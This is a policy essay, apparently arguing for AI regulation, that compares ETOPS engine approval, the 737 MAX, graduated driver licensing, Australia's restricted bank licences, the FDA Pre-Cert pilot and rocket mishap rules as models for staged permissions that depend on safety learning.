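- Boeing had to design the engines and their supporting systems to prevent shutdowns. Earlier designers had mainly needed to ensure that an aircraft could survive one.
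- It had to review problems on its previous aircraft and show what it had changed to prevent them on the 777.
- One engine of each type had to complete 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and one aircraft with each engine type had to make 1,000 real flights.
- The failures in flight testing had to be similar in kind and frequency to those expected on aircraft that already had 180-minute approval.
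- Boeing had to report and fix every problem that could affect ETOPS safety, both in testing and after the aircraft entered service.

A board from several FAA offices reviewed the results and made a recommendation to the official who made the decision. If a problem in testing required a major redesign, the agency could delay approval or grant a shorter diversion time. The choice of 3,000 cycles was also based on experience with earlier ETOPS aircraft, on which 99 per cent of the problems that led to shutdowns had appeared within that many cycles.

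Two of the seven parties that commented on the plan opposed approving aircraft for 180 minutes before they had service experience. One of them would have allowed 120 minutes at first, and 180 only after 20,000 engine-hours for engines based on existing technology, or 50,000 for those using new technology. Another commenter pointed out that 1,000 flights could not demonstrate such a low failure rate. The FAA agreed, and set no numerical shutdown rate for the tests. It relied instead on a looser pattern: aircraft with few design problems in testing had generally had few in service.

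The commenter's point was strong. Even if every test flight had lasted two hours, the aircraft would have logged only 4,000 engine-hours. An engine with a shutdown rate ten times the 0.02 limit would have had about a 45 per cent chance of completing those hours without a shutdown. Only 91 of the 1,000 flights lasted two hours or more, so the tests also gave little experience of long cruises.

The 777 entered service in June 1995 with engines from Pratt & Whitney, and versions with General Electric and Rolls-Royce engines followed. European regulators initially approved the aircraft for 120 minutes and required a year of service before approving 180. None of the three engine types had an in-flight shutdown in its first year. Their shutdown rates later peaked at 0.018, 0.021 and 0.016, and only the 0.021 rate exceeded the limit, for one month.

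These figures support the early approval, but the FAA was less comfortable with the underlying problems. All three engine types had significant design problems, and several might have caused shutdowns if mechanics had not found them by chance during other work. There were also maintenance lapses. Someone left a plastic shipping cap in an engine's oil line during a fleet upgrade, which led to a shutdown, and the same kind of mistake caused another six weeks later.

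Most of the early engine faults had left signs that the tests could have revealed. When engineers took the engines apart after the 3,000 cycles, they recorded worn or unusual parts but classed them as minor deviations. Nobody was required to work out what would happen if the wear continued, and some of the same conditions later caused shutdowns or diversions.

In 2003 the FAA proposed requiring a complete teardown after the engine test and an analysis of anything abnormal. It also proposed replacing the 1,000 mostly short flights with longer ones that included diversions on one engine. Appendix K now contains versions of both changes, so later manufacturers must meet a standard based partly on what went wrong with the 777.

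### Lessons from earlier aircraft

Appendix K opened the early route to any manufacturer in 2007. A company can still qualify with 250,000 engine-hours of service, or it can combine 15,000 engine-hours with most of the early tests. Companies using the early or combined route must meet the relevant-experience requirement, which is the closest thing in aviation to a rule that makes permission depend on safety learning.

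The company must first review the aircraft it has already certified and list the design, manufacturing, operational and maintenance problems that caused, or could have caused, an engine shutdown or a diversion. The list covers systems whose design depends on the number of engines, such as propulsion and electrical power. For each problem, the company must identify a specific corrective action on the new aircraft, unless the problem would have no significant effect on safety or reliability. The list must also cover parts from suppliers and similar equipment on other companies' aircraft, as far as the company can reasonably get the information.

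To get approval, manufacturers must run tests as well as give an account of their fixes. For example, because moisture has frozen in pressure lines in the past, they must repeatedly expose the new aircraft to humid and bad weather on the ground, then fly it for a long time at high altitude. They must also test any technology that is new to them and take apart an engine after a long run. They report each relevant problem to an FAA certification office and tell it about each proposed fix early enough for staff to review the fix before anyone makes it.

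One commenter on the 777 conditions objected that lessons from old aircraft are of little use for new technology. The FAA replied that some lessons carry over, such as better quality control or connectors that mechanics cannot attach the wrong way round. This answer is reasonable for engines, which change gradually. It would be weaker for an AI model with an ability that no earlier model had, because no earlier failure would have involved that ability.

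### Tracking reliability after approval

Once an aircraft has approval, its manufacturer must keep monitoring the world fleet and send airlines instructions for keeping the rate within the limit. According to training material from ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, the limit for a 120-minute aircraft tightens from 0.05 to 0.02 once all ETOPS operators have made the required fixes. For aircraft approved by the early route, the manufacturer also runs a test engine through more cycles than any engine in passenger service, to find faults caused by repeated use before they occur on passenger flights.

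If the fleet's rate rises above the limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it. It can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order, to require repairs or withdraw the ETOPS approval. It can do this even when no cause is dangerous on its own, if the causes together make the rate too high.

Each airline has its own engine shutdown rate, which can mislead when its fleet is small. The FAA gives the example of an airline with ten twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day. One shutdown gives it a rate of 0.014 for the next year. An airline with 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below 0.01. The FAA therefore does not revoke an airline's approval just because its rate is high. The airline must investigate each shutdown and report its corrective action. If the FAA finds a common or systemic cause, it can reduce the allowed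 diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline corrects the problem.

This approach also reduces the incentive to hide failures. If an airline could lose its routes over one shutdown, its pilots might feel pressure to keep a damaged engine running. An engine that loses power but keeps running does not count as a shutdown, though manufacturers must report many of those events separately. When the FAA wrote the 2007 rule, it also deleted an exception for reducing power during "normal troubleshooting", because companies could have used it to avoid reporting real problems.

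The record since 1985 is good. Twin-engine ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Before ETOPS, the FAA had thought the industry could not achieve a shutdown rate below 0.02, but the rate fell to 0.01 or lower. The agency credits better designs and maintenance that companies introduced to keep their fleets within the limits. Engines on larger aircraft improved too, which could mean the lessons spread or that engines were getting better anyway. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the rules, but the lists of causes and fixes show that at least some of it came from learning.

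### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a new aircraft gets less scrutiny because of an older one's record. The FAA approved the first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as an amendment to that original approval. This meant the review could concentrate on what had changed, and pilots of the previous model needed to learn only the differences. Boeing had a financial reason to keep those differences small, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

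The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected its handling in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. The first version worked only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and allowed it to act on a reading from a single sensor.

Boeing's technical pilots did not tell the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the expansion, and the group agreed to leave MCAS out of the training requirements. Other Boeing employees had told FAA staff in a different office. The FAA had also delegated much of the safety review to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the agency in fragments, which made its importance hard to see.

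In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights by Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond as they would to a similar one on older 737s, but the crews faced several alarms at once while MCAS kept activating.

The FAA was also slow to withdraw its permission. After the first crash, it reminded pilots how to respond and waited for Boeing to change the software. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and after many other countries had done so.

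Appendix K requires a manufacturer to search its earlier aircraft for problems and show that it has dealt with them on the new one. With the MAX, the earlier aircraft served mainly as evidence that pilots and regulators already knew what to expect. Reusing evidence can still be reasonable, but only if the regulator knows what has changed. For more powerful versions of the 777's engines, the FAA accepted the original long tests because the hardware was similar, but it also required new tests tailored to the changes. Appendix K might not have caught MCAS, which was flight-control software and not part of the engines or their power supply.

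In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with US prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. The FAA had cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors. It required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the plane again. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose the details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA still depends on manufacturers to report later changes to those systems.

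## Graduated driving licences

Unlike an airline, which can show the FAA its engines' record, a new driver has no record. Many governments therefore make new drivers start under supervision and lift restrictions in steps, a system called graduated driver licensing (GDL). New Zealand introduced the first complete version in 1987, according to *Graduated driver licensing*, Baughan and Simpson's 2002 review for the British government. American states began adopting GDL in 1996. Because they adopted different rules at different times, researchers can compare crash rates with and without the rules, which nobody could do for ETOPS.

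### The three tiers

New drivers first drive under supervision, then alone with restrictions, and finally with a full licence. The table shows Maryland's rules for teenagers, mostly as described in *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training* (Farmer and Wells, 2015).

| Tier | What the driver may do | What opens the next tier |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Drive with an experienced adult in the car | Nine months with the permit, 60 hours of practice, an approved course, a road test and a minimum age of 16½ |
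| Restricted | Drive alone, but not from midnight to 5 a.m., and with no teenage passengers for the first five months | 18 months without a conviction for a moving violation |
| Full | Drive at any hour with any passengers | – |

The restrictions follow from how people learn. Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, explain that handling a car takes less conscious attention with practice. A driver who has mastered the basics by day has more attention left for driving at night or, where the law allows it, talking on the phone.

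Most requirements for moving up a tier are based on time or a clean record. Under the US government's model system, drivers must go six months without a crash or conviction in the supervised tier and another 12 in the restricted tier. A few places also test for a specific skill. In British Columbia, drivers leaving the restricted tier must take a second road test and point out the hazards around them.

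A badly chosen limit can increase crashes. Ontario banned learners from driving between midnight and 5 a.m. and from using motorways without an instructor. Baughan and Simpson report an estimate that such a curfew would cut young drivers' involvement in fatal crashes by 24 per cent and the distance they drove by only 4 per cent. But the motorway ban was likely to increase crashes, because fast roads are among the safest.

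### Fewer fatal crashes at 16, more at 18

In 2011 Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall published a national evaluation in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, using quarterly data on fatal crashes in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. The table compares stronger systems, which restricted both night driving and passengers, with no graduated system. Its figures come from the study's abstract, as reprinted in a State of Connecticut notice (2011).

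| Driver's age | Average fatal crash rate per 100,000 people a year | Difference under a stronger system | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | –26% | –35% to –16% |
| 17 | 36.9 | –9% | –17% to +1% |
| 18 | 46.2 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | 44.0 | +5% | –2% to +13% |
| 16 to 19 together | – | –3% | –8% to +3% |

The large benefit at 16 almost disappears when the four ages are combined. *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems and Graduated Driver Licensing Program* (Masten, 2011), a dissertation based on the same period, estimated that special licensing rules for teenagers had prevented a net 544 involvements in fatal crashes over 12 years, or about 45 a year nationwide. But the interval for all four ages includes zero, so the rules may have had no net effect.

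Masten suggests that some teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the rules, which in most states apply only to younger beginners. After California adopted its system, fewer people got licences at 16 and 17 and more did at 18 and 19. These late starters did not have to take driver education, and they made up a larger share of drivers their age. Because the study measures crashes per person, not per driver, more beginners at 18 would raise the rate at that age. The smaller rise at 19 fits this explanation, but Masten could not test it without reliable national data on when people got their licences.

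Other studies agree about the youngest drivers but not about 18-year-olds. McCartt and colleagues' *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (2010) linked the best-rated laws to 30 per cent fewer fatal crashes at ages 15 to 17, compared with the worst-rated, but found no reliable change at 18. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* (2014) cites a later study by Fell and colleagues that did find higher rates at 18.

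Evidence from Massachusetts, which tightened its rules in 2007, contrasts with the national finding about fatal crashes. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* (Kaafarani and colleagues) reports that crashes of all kinds fell by 37 per cent at ages 16 and 17, by 25 per cent at 18 to 20, and by 15 per cent at 25 to 29, an age group the rules did not cover. These results come from one state and mostly involve minor crashes, so they do not refute the national finding. They do suggest that graduated licensing can be introduced without increasing crashes at 18.

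*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) looks more directly at people who start late, following 136,643 people in Ohio who applied for a licence between the ages of 16 and 24. Applicants under 18, who had to follow the graduated rules and take training, did better in the licence test than older applicants, who were exempt. They also crashed less in their first months than people who got their licences at 18. This is consistent with late starters missing something useful, but the two groups may also differ in how much they drive, which the researchers could not measure.

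### Learning, restriction and age

Masten lists four ways in which a compulsory learner period could reduce crashes. It delays driving, leads fewer people to get a licence, gives learners more practice, and replaces solo driving with supervised driving, which is very safe. Only the extra practice is safety learning, because the other three would reduce crashes even if nobody became a better driver.

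In New Zealand, much of the benefit seems to have come from less driving. After the 1987 reform, hospital admissions for car crash injuries fell by 23 per cent among people aged 15 to 19, but also by 16 per cent among drivers aged 25 and over, whom the rules did not affect. The researchers therefore credited graduated licensing with a reduction of only about 7 per cent, according to Baughan and Simpson's review. Licensing figures suggested that even this reduction might have come from fewer teenagers having licences.

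Maryland's original 1979 system required young drivers to go six months without a violation, and their daytime crashes fell by about 5 per cent. The improvement did not continue after they left the restricted tier. If they had learned to drive more safely, some of it should have lasted, so they were probably just being careful while a violation could delay their full licence.

The details of American laws also suggest that age and delay matter a great deal. Masten found that the minimum age for a full licence brought the largest net safety benefits, followed by the length of the learner period. Requiring a certain number of supervised hours brought no net benefit. One possible reason is that a licensing office can check how long someone has held a permit, but usually has to rely on a parent to report the hours of practice.

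Sweden provides better evidence that practice itself helps. In 1993 it lowered the age for starting supervised driving from 17½ to 16 but kept the age for driving alone at 18. People who started early averaged 118 hours of training and practice before their test, compared with 47 hours under the old system. Baughan and Simpson report that new drivers became substantially safer, which could not have been the result of licensing them later. But early starters tended to come from better-off families, and Norway's results were less encouraging.

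Drivers also still have much to learn after supervised practice. *Graduated driver licensing in the Isle of Man*, by the British transport research company TRL, reports that most of this learning happens in the first 1,000 to 3,000 miles of driving alone. A system that only delayed those miles would delay the crashes too. The restricted tier is meant to avoid this by letting drivers gain experience alone while keeping them out of the most dangerous conditions.

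### Time off for taking a course

Several governments tried to encourage learning by shortening the wait for drivers who took an approved course. In Ontario, the course reduced the supervised period from 12 months to eight. In Nova Scotia and British Columbia, it cut the wait from six months to three. New Zealand once let drivers halve both their supervised and restricted periods, but in 1999 it ended the reduction for the supervised period and made the one for the restricted period smaller.

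In early results published in 1998, Ontario's transport ministry reported that among restricted-tier drivers aged 16 to 19, those who had taken a driver education course had 45 per cent more collisions per driver than those who had not. Its researchers urged caution about this finding because most earlier studies had found no link between driver education and crashes.

Baughan and Simpson point out that the course may not have been to blame. Drivers who used the discount had four fewer months to practise under supervision. They also started driving alone sooner, so they probably spent more time driving alone while researchers were counting crashes. People who wanted a licence quickly may also have differed from other learners. The comparison cannot separate these causes, but it does not support the idea that the certificate made up for the lost months of practice.

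In 2007 the Auditor General of Ontario reported that the roughly 55 per cent of new drivers who enrolled in the course had significantly higher collision rates than the rest, and advised the ministry to reconsider the discount. By 2009 the ministry had hired a research foundation to develop a way to evaluate it. The discount stayed in place, and a 2023 audit again found more collisions among drivers who had taken the course and used the discount, according to CTV News' *Ontario G driving test changes done without safety evaluations, auditor finds*.

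The later audit also showed that drivers could easily get the certificate without completing the training. Between 2018 and 2020, people posing as students made 33 visits to driving schools. More than half of the schools let them shorten or abandon the training and still gave them certificates. The ministry later revoked the licences of five schools. The Auditor General of Ontario also found that some schools taught students the exact routes that examiners used. City drivers who took their test in a suburban or rural centre had more collisions afterwards than their peers, which suggests that some had picked an easier test.

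The discount turned a course meant to make driving safer into a way to start driving alone sooner. A school that sold the certificate with less training offered its customers a better deal, and the school did not have to pay if they later crashed.

### The DeKalb County trial

The comparisons in Ontario are hard to interpret because drivers chose whether to take the course. In an American trial between 1977 and 1981, researchers instead randomly assigned more than 16,000 secondary school students in DeKalb County, Georgia, to one of three groups. One group was offered about 70 hours of the best driver education then available, another a basic 20-hour course, and the third no course from the trial. The results below come from *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement* (de Winter and Kovacsova, 2016).

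| Result | 70-hour course | 20-hour course | No course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct actions in a later road test | 68.8% | 64.8% | 62.1% |
| Licensed within six months of the course or of turning 16 | 70.6% | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| Crashes per licensed driver in the first six months | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.122 |
| Students with at least one crash by the end of 1981 | 28.6% | 26.5% | 26.8% |

The long course improved its students' driving in the road test. Those who finished it and got a licence also had about 16 per cent fewer crashes in their first six months than licensed drivers from the group without a course. But more of the trained students had licences. Multiplying the share licensed within six months by the crashes per licensed driver gives about 0.072 crashes per student for both the long course and no course. This rough calculation shows how extra drivers could cancel out the whole benefit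 of better driving.

The original analysis found no significant difference in crashes between the three groups as a whole. Adrian Lund and colleagues later reanalysed the data, adjusting for students' grades and family background. They estimated that students assigned to the long course were 16 per cent more likely to get a licence than those without a course, and 11 per cent more likely to crash. Peck (1996), in a review for California's licensing department, also concluded that the training increased teenage accidents by leading students to get licences earlier.

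Graduated licences did not yet exist in the United States, so a time discount did not cause this. Training alone can bring people onto the road sooner. In a New Zealand trial covered in *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts, 2001), young men who took a course got their licences after 111 days on average, compared with 300 for those who did not. For young women, the figures were 105 and 415 days.

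Researchers disagree about which measure matters. Crashes per licensed driver indicate whether training makes people drive more safely, though in DeKalb this measure is biased towards the course because students with good grades were more likely to finish it. Crashes per student assigned to the course indicate how a government's offer of the course affects the public. A regulator that lets AI developers expand in return for learning would similarly need to measure both harm per user and total harm. If learning a lesson lets a developer double its users, harm per user must halve to keep total harm the same.

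The trial also shows that a crash-free period is weak evidence that a driver is safe. The drivers without a course averaged 0.122 crashes in their first six months, so at least 87 per cent of them had no crash and would have passed a gate that required six months without one.

A new trial may settle some of the dispute. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to assign about 1,000 Pennsylvania learners to six hours with an instructor, a two-hour online course on hazards, or a course that teaches no driving skills. A phone app will record how far they drive, which the DeKalb researchers could not do for every student. The main measure of safety is hard braking per 100 miles, a stand-in for crashes. The researchers expect to finish collecting data in December 2027.

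### Self-driving cars and AI models

Sivak and Schoettle argued that the reason for licensing teenagers in stages does not apply to self-driving cars. A computer does not need months of practice before it can divide its attention. In their view, a car either has the hardware and software for a situation or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, experience elsewhere will not help. Driving by day does not help it see at night, because that depends on sensors that work in low light, and driving in good weather does not prepare it for snow.

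They allow one exception, for a manufacturer that is confident in its cars except in certain conditions, for example at night and in snow. The cars could pass a test for the conditions they can handle and get a provisional licence that excludes the others. When the manufacturer had better sensors or software, the updated car would take an unrestricted test. The licence would still expand in steps, as California's permits for driverless cars do, but each step would depend on a new ability and a new test rather than on time spent on the road.

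Teenagers drive better as they gain experience, but an AI model whose weights stay the same does not improve with use. Six months of use by a million people may reveal its faults. Staff at the company then have to notice each problem, work out its cause and change the model or its safeguards. A waiting period is therefore useful only if the developer does that work.

The claim that experience in one condition cannot help in another is weaker for AI models than for sensors. A camera that cannot see in the dark will not improve with more daytime driving. But an AI model uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so retraining it on one kind of failure can change how it behaves elsewhere, for better or worse. Sivak and Schoettle themselves accept that machine learning is essential to developing self-driving cars. A developer has to test whether a safety improvement carries over to new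 situations, and a regulator should not assume that it does or that it doesn't.

A restricted licence is also harder to define for a general AI model than for a car. A manufacturer can keep its cars parked at night, but people can ask a chatbot about anything. A ban on one subject works only if the software detects every request about it. Limits on tools are easier to enforce. A model with no access to a company's payment system cannot send the company's money, whatever a user asks.

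## Licences that depend on the firm's record

Under graduated licensing, regulators assess the driver, and separate rules cover the car. Two regulators tried a similar approach with companies, assessing how a company works as well as what it sells, but both schemes have ended. Australia let new banks open and hold a small amount of customers' money while they built up their systems. The US FDA tested whether medical-software companies with good working practices could have lighter reviews of their products.

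### Australia's restricted banking licence

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, introduced the restricted licence in 2018 for start-ups that did not yet have the money, staff and systems for a full licence. APRA hoped that an official milestone would help them attract investors. Gilbert + Tobin's *APRA establishes new restricted ADI licensing framework* explains that a company had two years to qualify for a full licence or leave banking. ("ADI" stands for authorised deposit-taking institution, the legal term for a bank.) Graduated driving licences have no such deadline, and a teenager who waits long enough can usually move up a tier.

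The exposure limit capped a restricted bank's deposits at A$2 million in total and A$250,000 from any one customer, so eight customers could reach the total. The Australian government guarantees deposits up to the same A$250,000 if a bank fails. The revised rules in APRA's *ADIs* (2021) added more protection by requiring a restricted bank to have at least A$3 million of its owners' money, plus a reserve of about A$1 million to pay for closing down. It also had to keep enough cash and similar assets to repay every deposit.

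Under these terms, customers were very unlikely to lose money in the first stage, but the bank could earn almost nothing from deposits while it paid for staff and computers. When APRA first proposed the licence in 2017, it did not expect holders to be "actively conducting banking business", according to its *Licensing for authorised deposit-taking institutions* (2026). The first stage could show whether a company was able to hire managers, write policies and build software, but not whether it would make money as a bank.

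### Volt, Xinja and 86 400

| Bank | Restricted licence | Full licence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt | May 2018 | January 2019 | Returned A$107 million to 5,730 customers in 2022 |
| Xinja | December 2018 | September 2019 | Returned A$252 million to 37,884 customers in 2020–21 |
| 86 400 | None | July 2019 | Sold to National Australia Bank in 2021 |

Volt received the first restricted licence, which allowed it to take deposits. Banking Day's *Volt bank claims licence milestone* reported that Volt planned to spend the next six months getting the full licence, however. Volt and Xinja both got the full licence, which has no deposit cap, within about nine months.

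Fifteen months later, Xinja held about 126 times as much in deposits as the restricted licence had allowed. But it had not made any loans, Kane reported in *Bank relinquishes banking licence*. Banks usually make money by lending at a higher rate than they pay depositors, so each new savings account added to Xinja's costs without adding to its income. The company lost A$36 million in the year to June 2020. Euromoney's *Xinja's Australian neobank dream comes to an end* reported that a Dubai investment group had promised it A$433 million, but the pandemic delayed the money. In December 2020 Xinja announced it would stop being a bank. FX News Group's *Australian regulator revokes Xinja Bank's ADI licence* (2021) reported that it was the first Australian bank to return all its customers' deposits.

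Volt lasted longer but could not raise enough money to continue. It announced its exit in June 2022 and finished returning deposits within four weeks, according to APRA's *Volt Bank return of deposits successfully completed* (2022).

86 400, backed by the established payments company Cuscal, took the direct route to a full licence. It offered home loans as well as savings accounts. National Australia Bank, one of the country's four largest banks, bought it and merged it with its own online bank. 86 400's customers kept their accounts, but the sale did little to increase competition, the reason for encouraging new banks.

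No depositor at Volt or Xinja lost their savings, so the safeguards worked. The requirements for a full licence worked less well. APRA did not require Xinja to have a product that earned money from lending, and Xinja had none when it received its full licence.

### The 2021 revision

APRA began reviewing its approach in August 2020, four months before Xinja's announcement. APRA (2021) said the regime needed to put more weight on whether a bank could last and less on the short-term goal of getting a licence. Finextra's *Australia to impose tighter restrictions on new challenger banks* quoted John Lonsdale, APRA's deputy chair, as saying the regulator had gained "a deeper understanding of the challenges" facing new banks.

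The revised rules dealt with the gap that Xinja had exposed. Before moving to a full licence, a restricted bank had to launch at least one product that earned income and one deposit product. Before taking deposits, it also had to complete a plan for leaving banking while it could still pay its debts, without relying on the government's guarantee. APRA clarified how much capital new banks needed at each stage and supervised them more closely after they received a full licence.

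The exit plan is a useful condition for any staged permission. A regulator will hesitate to close a company if thousands of customers would suffer, and a tested way to return their money makes it easier for the regulator to act.

The product launch was a limited test because APRA expected the first depositors to be the bank's staff and their friends and families. Their deposits could show whether payments arrived and whether the software recorded them correctly, but not whether strangers would choose the bank. APRA's own paper listed the main dangers for a new bank as early losses, the need to win customers quickly and dependence on investors for more capital. These all become serious after the bank receives its full licence and tries to grow.

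Starting with a restricted licence does not seem to have made banks more likely to survive. By July 2025, APRA had granted seven restricted licences, and five of the holders had become full banks. APRA's *Improving the licensing framework for authorised deposit-taking institutions* (2025) reports that two of those five had closed, compared with four of the 12 new banks that had gone straight to a full licence. Kane's *RADI program to be scrapped* (2026) reports that in1bank, another of the five, gave up its licence in May 2026. The numbers are small, and the two groups are not alike, because stronger companies could skip the restricted stage.

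APRA concluded that the restricted licence had not achieved its purpose. Investors were reluctant even after a company had reached its milestones, and building a bank in phases used up a lot of capital. Former holders told the regulator that they had struggled to keep enough capital for two years. AFIA (2025), a finance industry body, wanted to keep the licence and proposed a longer restricted period, gradual expansion of products and capital requirements that rose in stages. APRA decided against it. APRA's *A more efficient and transparent bank licensing framework* (2026) replaced the two routes with one set of criteria, which an applicant must meet within 12 months. APRA published the final version in November 2026.

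The original design also had a very large jump between its two stages. Volt and Xinja went from a deposit limit of A$2 million to no cap. In 2021 APRA made deposit restrictions part of its approach to banks with new full licences. For Volt and Xinja, a middle stage of perhaps A$50 million could have shown whether they could attract borrowers while much less money was at stake. They would have waited longer for the cap to be removed, but with more income in the meantime. A first limit for an AI developer could cause a similar problem if it is too low for the developer to produce the evidence it needs for the next gate.

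### The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot

The FDA struggled to keep up with medical software, such as apps that look for irregular heartbeats, because such software can change every few weeks and US law on medical devices dates from 1976. In 2017 the agency started a pilot called Pre-Cert, short for precertification, with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* describes the idea as clearing products according to how much regulators trust the manufacturer.

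FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes how Pre-Cert was meant to work. The agency would first appraise the company, then decide whether a particular product needed a review before sale and, if so, carry out a shorter one. Afterwards the company would monitor how the product performed in use.

In the appraisal, a company had to show a "culture of quality". FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) lists 12 elements, including leadership, staff, risk management, control of software changes, supplier oversight, testing and maintenance. FDA staff visited some companies and examined others remotely. They collected 250 possible indicators and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a faulty update). They found these indicators more informative than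 a company's written procedures alone.

The agency also noticed that companies differed in maturity. Some could show that they followed their documented processes. Others could show that they used their indicators to support the safety of their products. The most mature could cite particular occasions when an indicator had led them to improve a process or a device. This last level is close to demonstrated safety learning, because it requires a company to have made a change as well as kept a record.

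The FDA struggled to turn all this into a decision. It had not set criteria for the first appraisals because it did not want to fix the method too early, and the results were too vague for regulatory decisions. Each company also measured its work differently. When FDA reviewers tried using appraisals in place of some of the usual paperwork, they could work with either a brief statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report, but medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered.

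### Why the FDA stopped

In 2022 the FDA concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing powers. There were several legal obstacles:

- A US law on paperwork requires an agency to get approval before it collects the same information from ten or more people or companies. The FDA therefore kept the pilot to nine.
- It could not make the companies provide anything beyond what existing law already required. They volunteered extra information, but in forms that were hard to compare.
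- It could formally use the new approach only for De Novo requests, a route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices. Few products from nine companies qualified.
- A De Novo decision creates a category that other manufacturers can use for equivalent devices. Any special terms written for an appraised company would also have applied to companies that the FDA had never appraised.

US medical device law ties permission to a type of product. The FDA could not tie it to a trustworthy company instead without a change in the law, so the agency asked Congress for new powers.

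But new powers would not have solved everything. The FDA found that an appraisal could not replace a review of each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products. It was not yet ready to say which low-risk products could go on sale after an appraisal alone. The pilot also assumed that good development processes lead to safe software, but with only nine companies and few eligible devices, it could do little to test that assumption.

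### Good processes, wrong risk

In both schemes, a company could do well on what the regulator examined while the main danger was somewhere else. Xinja built a working bank with no source of income. Similarly, a medical-software company might fix every reported defect within a day and test each update thoroughly, but have a heart app that was developed with data from young adults and misses most irregular heartbeats in people over 70. The code would work as the engineers intended, so only a clinical study of older patients would reveal the fault, and nobody would see a reason to run one given the company's excellent defect figures.

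A company can also game the indicators once its freedom depends on them. It can reduce complaints by making it harder to complain, and avoid a rollback by leaving a faulty update in place. The FAA similarly worried that pilots might keep a damaged engine running to protect an airline's record.

An AI developer could investigate every incident and document every test, yet still train a model with a dangerous ability that its tests did not cover. This is a reason to test a firm's models even when the firm has a good record. The FDA reached a similar conclusion about medical devices.

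### The case for regulating the developer

Tests of each model have the opposite weakness, because they miss conduct that is not part of any product. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give two examples: how a company protects secret research methods, and whether it watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. A regulator that acted only when a company submitted a model would miss both, and could also miss the internal use of models that Kwon and Casper describe. A licence for the firm can set conditions that apply at all times.

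Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that rules based on a model's training compute are becoming less reliable. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, released that year, was better at mathematics and coding than many larger models but was almost certainly trained with fewer operations than that. Newer models also improve when given more computing time to work on an answer, which a training threshold does not count. Training compute is also hard to measure, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include failed runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. Companies would have a reason to argue for whatever kept them under the limit.

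Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute, rather than to particular models or uses. This would cover a large developer's small models along with its big ones. It could miss a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model, so a spending threshold does not remove the need to watch for new abilities elsewhere. They accept that rules for models and their uses still have a place.

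Unlike Pre-Cert, their proposal does not suggest that companies with good records should face lighter tests. It uses a company's size to decide who must follow the rules. A regulator could license a developer based on its security, internal use of models and handling of incidents, and still require separate evidence about each model before a wider release. The FDA suggested a similar division for medical software, with one appraisal of the practices shared across a company's products and individual reviews for what that appraisal cannot reveal.

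An overall score for each developer would be hard to validate. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, about as many companies as the FDA had in its pilot. That is too few to tell whether developers with higher scores cause less harm. A regulator could more easily check a single improvement by asking which indicator revealed a problem, what the company changed, and whether the problem became rarer in tests the company had not seen in advance.

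## Rocket launches after an accident

When a commercial rocket launch goes wrong in the United States, the FAA usually grounds that type of rocket until the company has explained the failure and said what it will change. The company itself documents these lessons.

### From mishap to next flight

The FAA calls such a failure a mishap. Its *Compliance, Enforcement & Mishap* lists nine kinds, including a serious injury, hazardous debris outside the planned area, the unplanned loss of the vehicle and failure to complete a launch as planned. A company must send a first written report within five days and then investigate under a plan the FAA approved in advance.

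Companies had 50 mishaps in 433 launches between 2000 and January 2023, according to Payload, a space industry news site. The FAA can investigate a mishap itself, but GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FAA let the company investigate in every case where the agency had the lead. The FAA says each rocket is so specialised that its builder is best placed to find the cause.

A company can resume launches after an accident in two ways. It can finish its investigation and submit a final report that lists the causes and corrective actions. The FAA closes the investigation if it accepts the report, and the company must carry out the corrective actions and meet the other terms of its licence before it launches. Alternatively, the company can ask to launch while the investigation is open. It must show that it has measures in place to prevent a repeat and that the next flight will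 not put the public at unacceptable risk.

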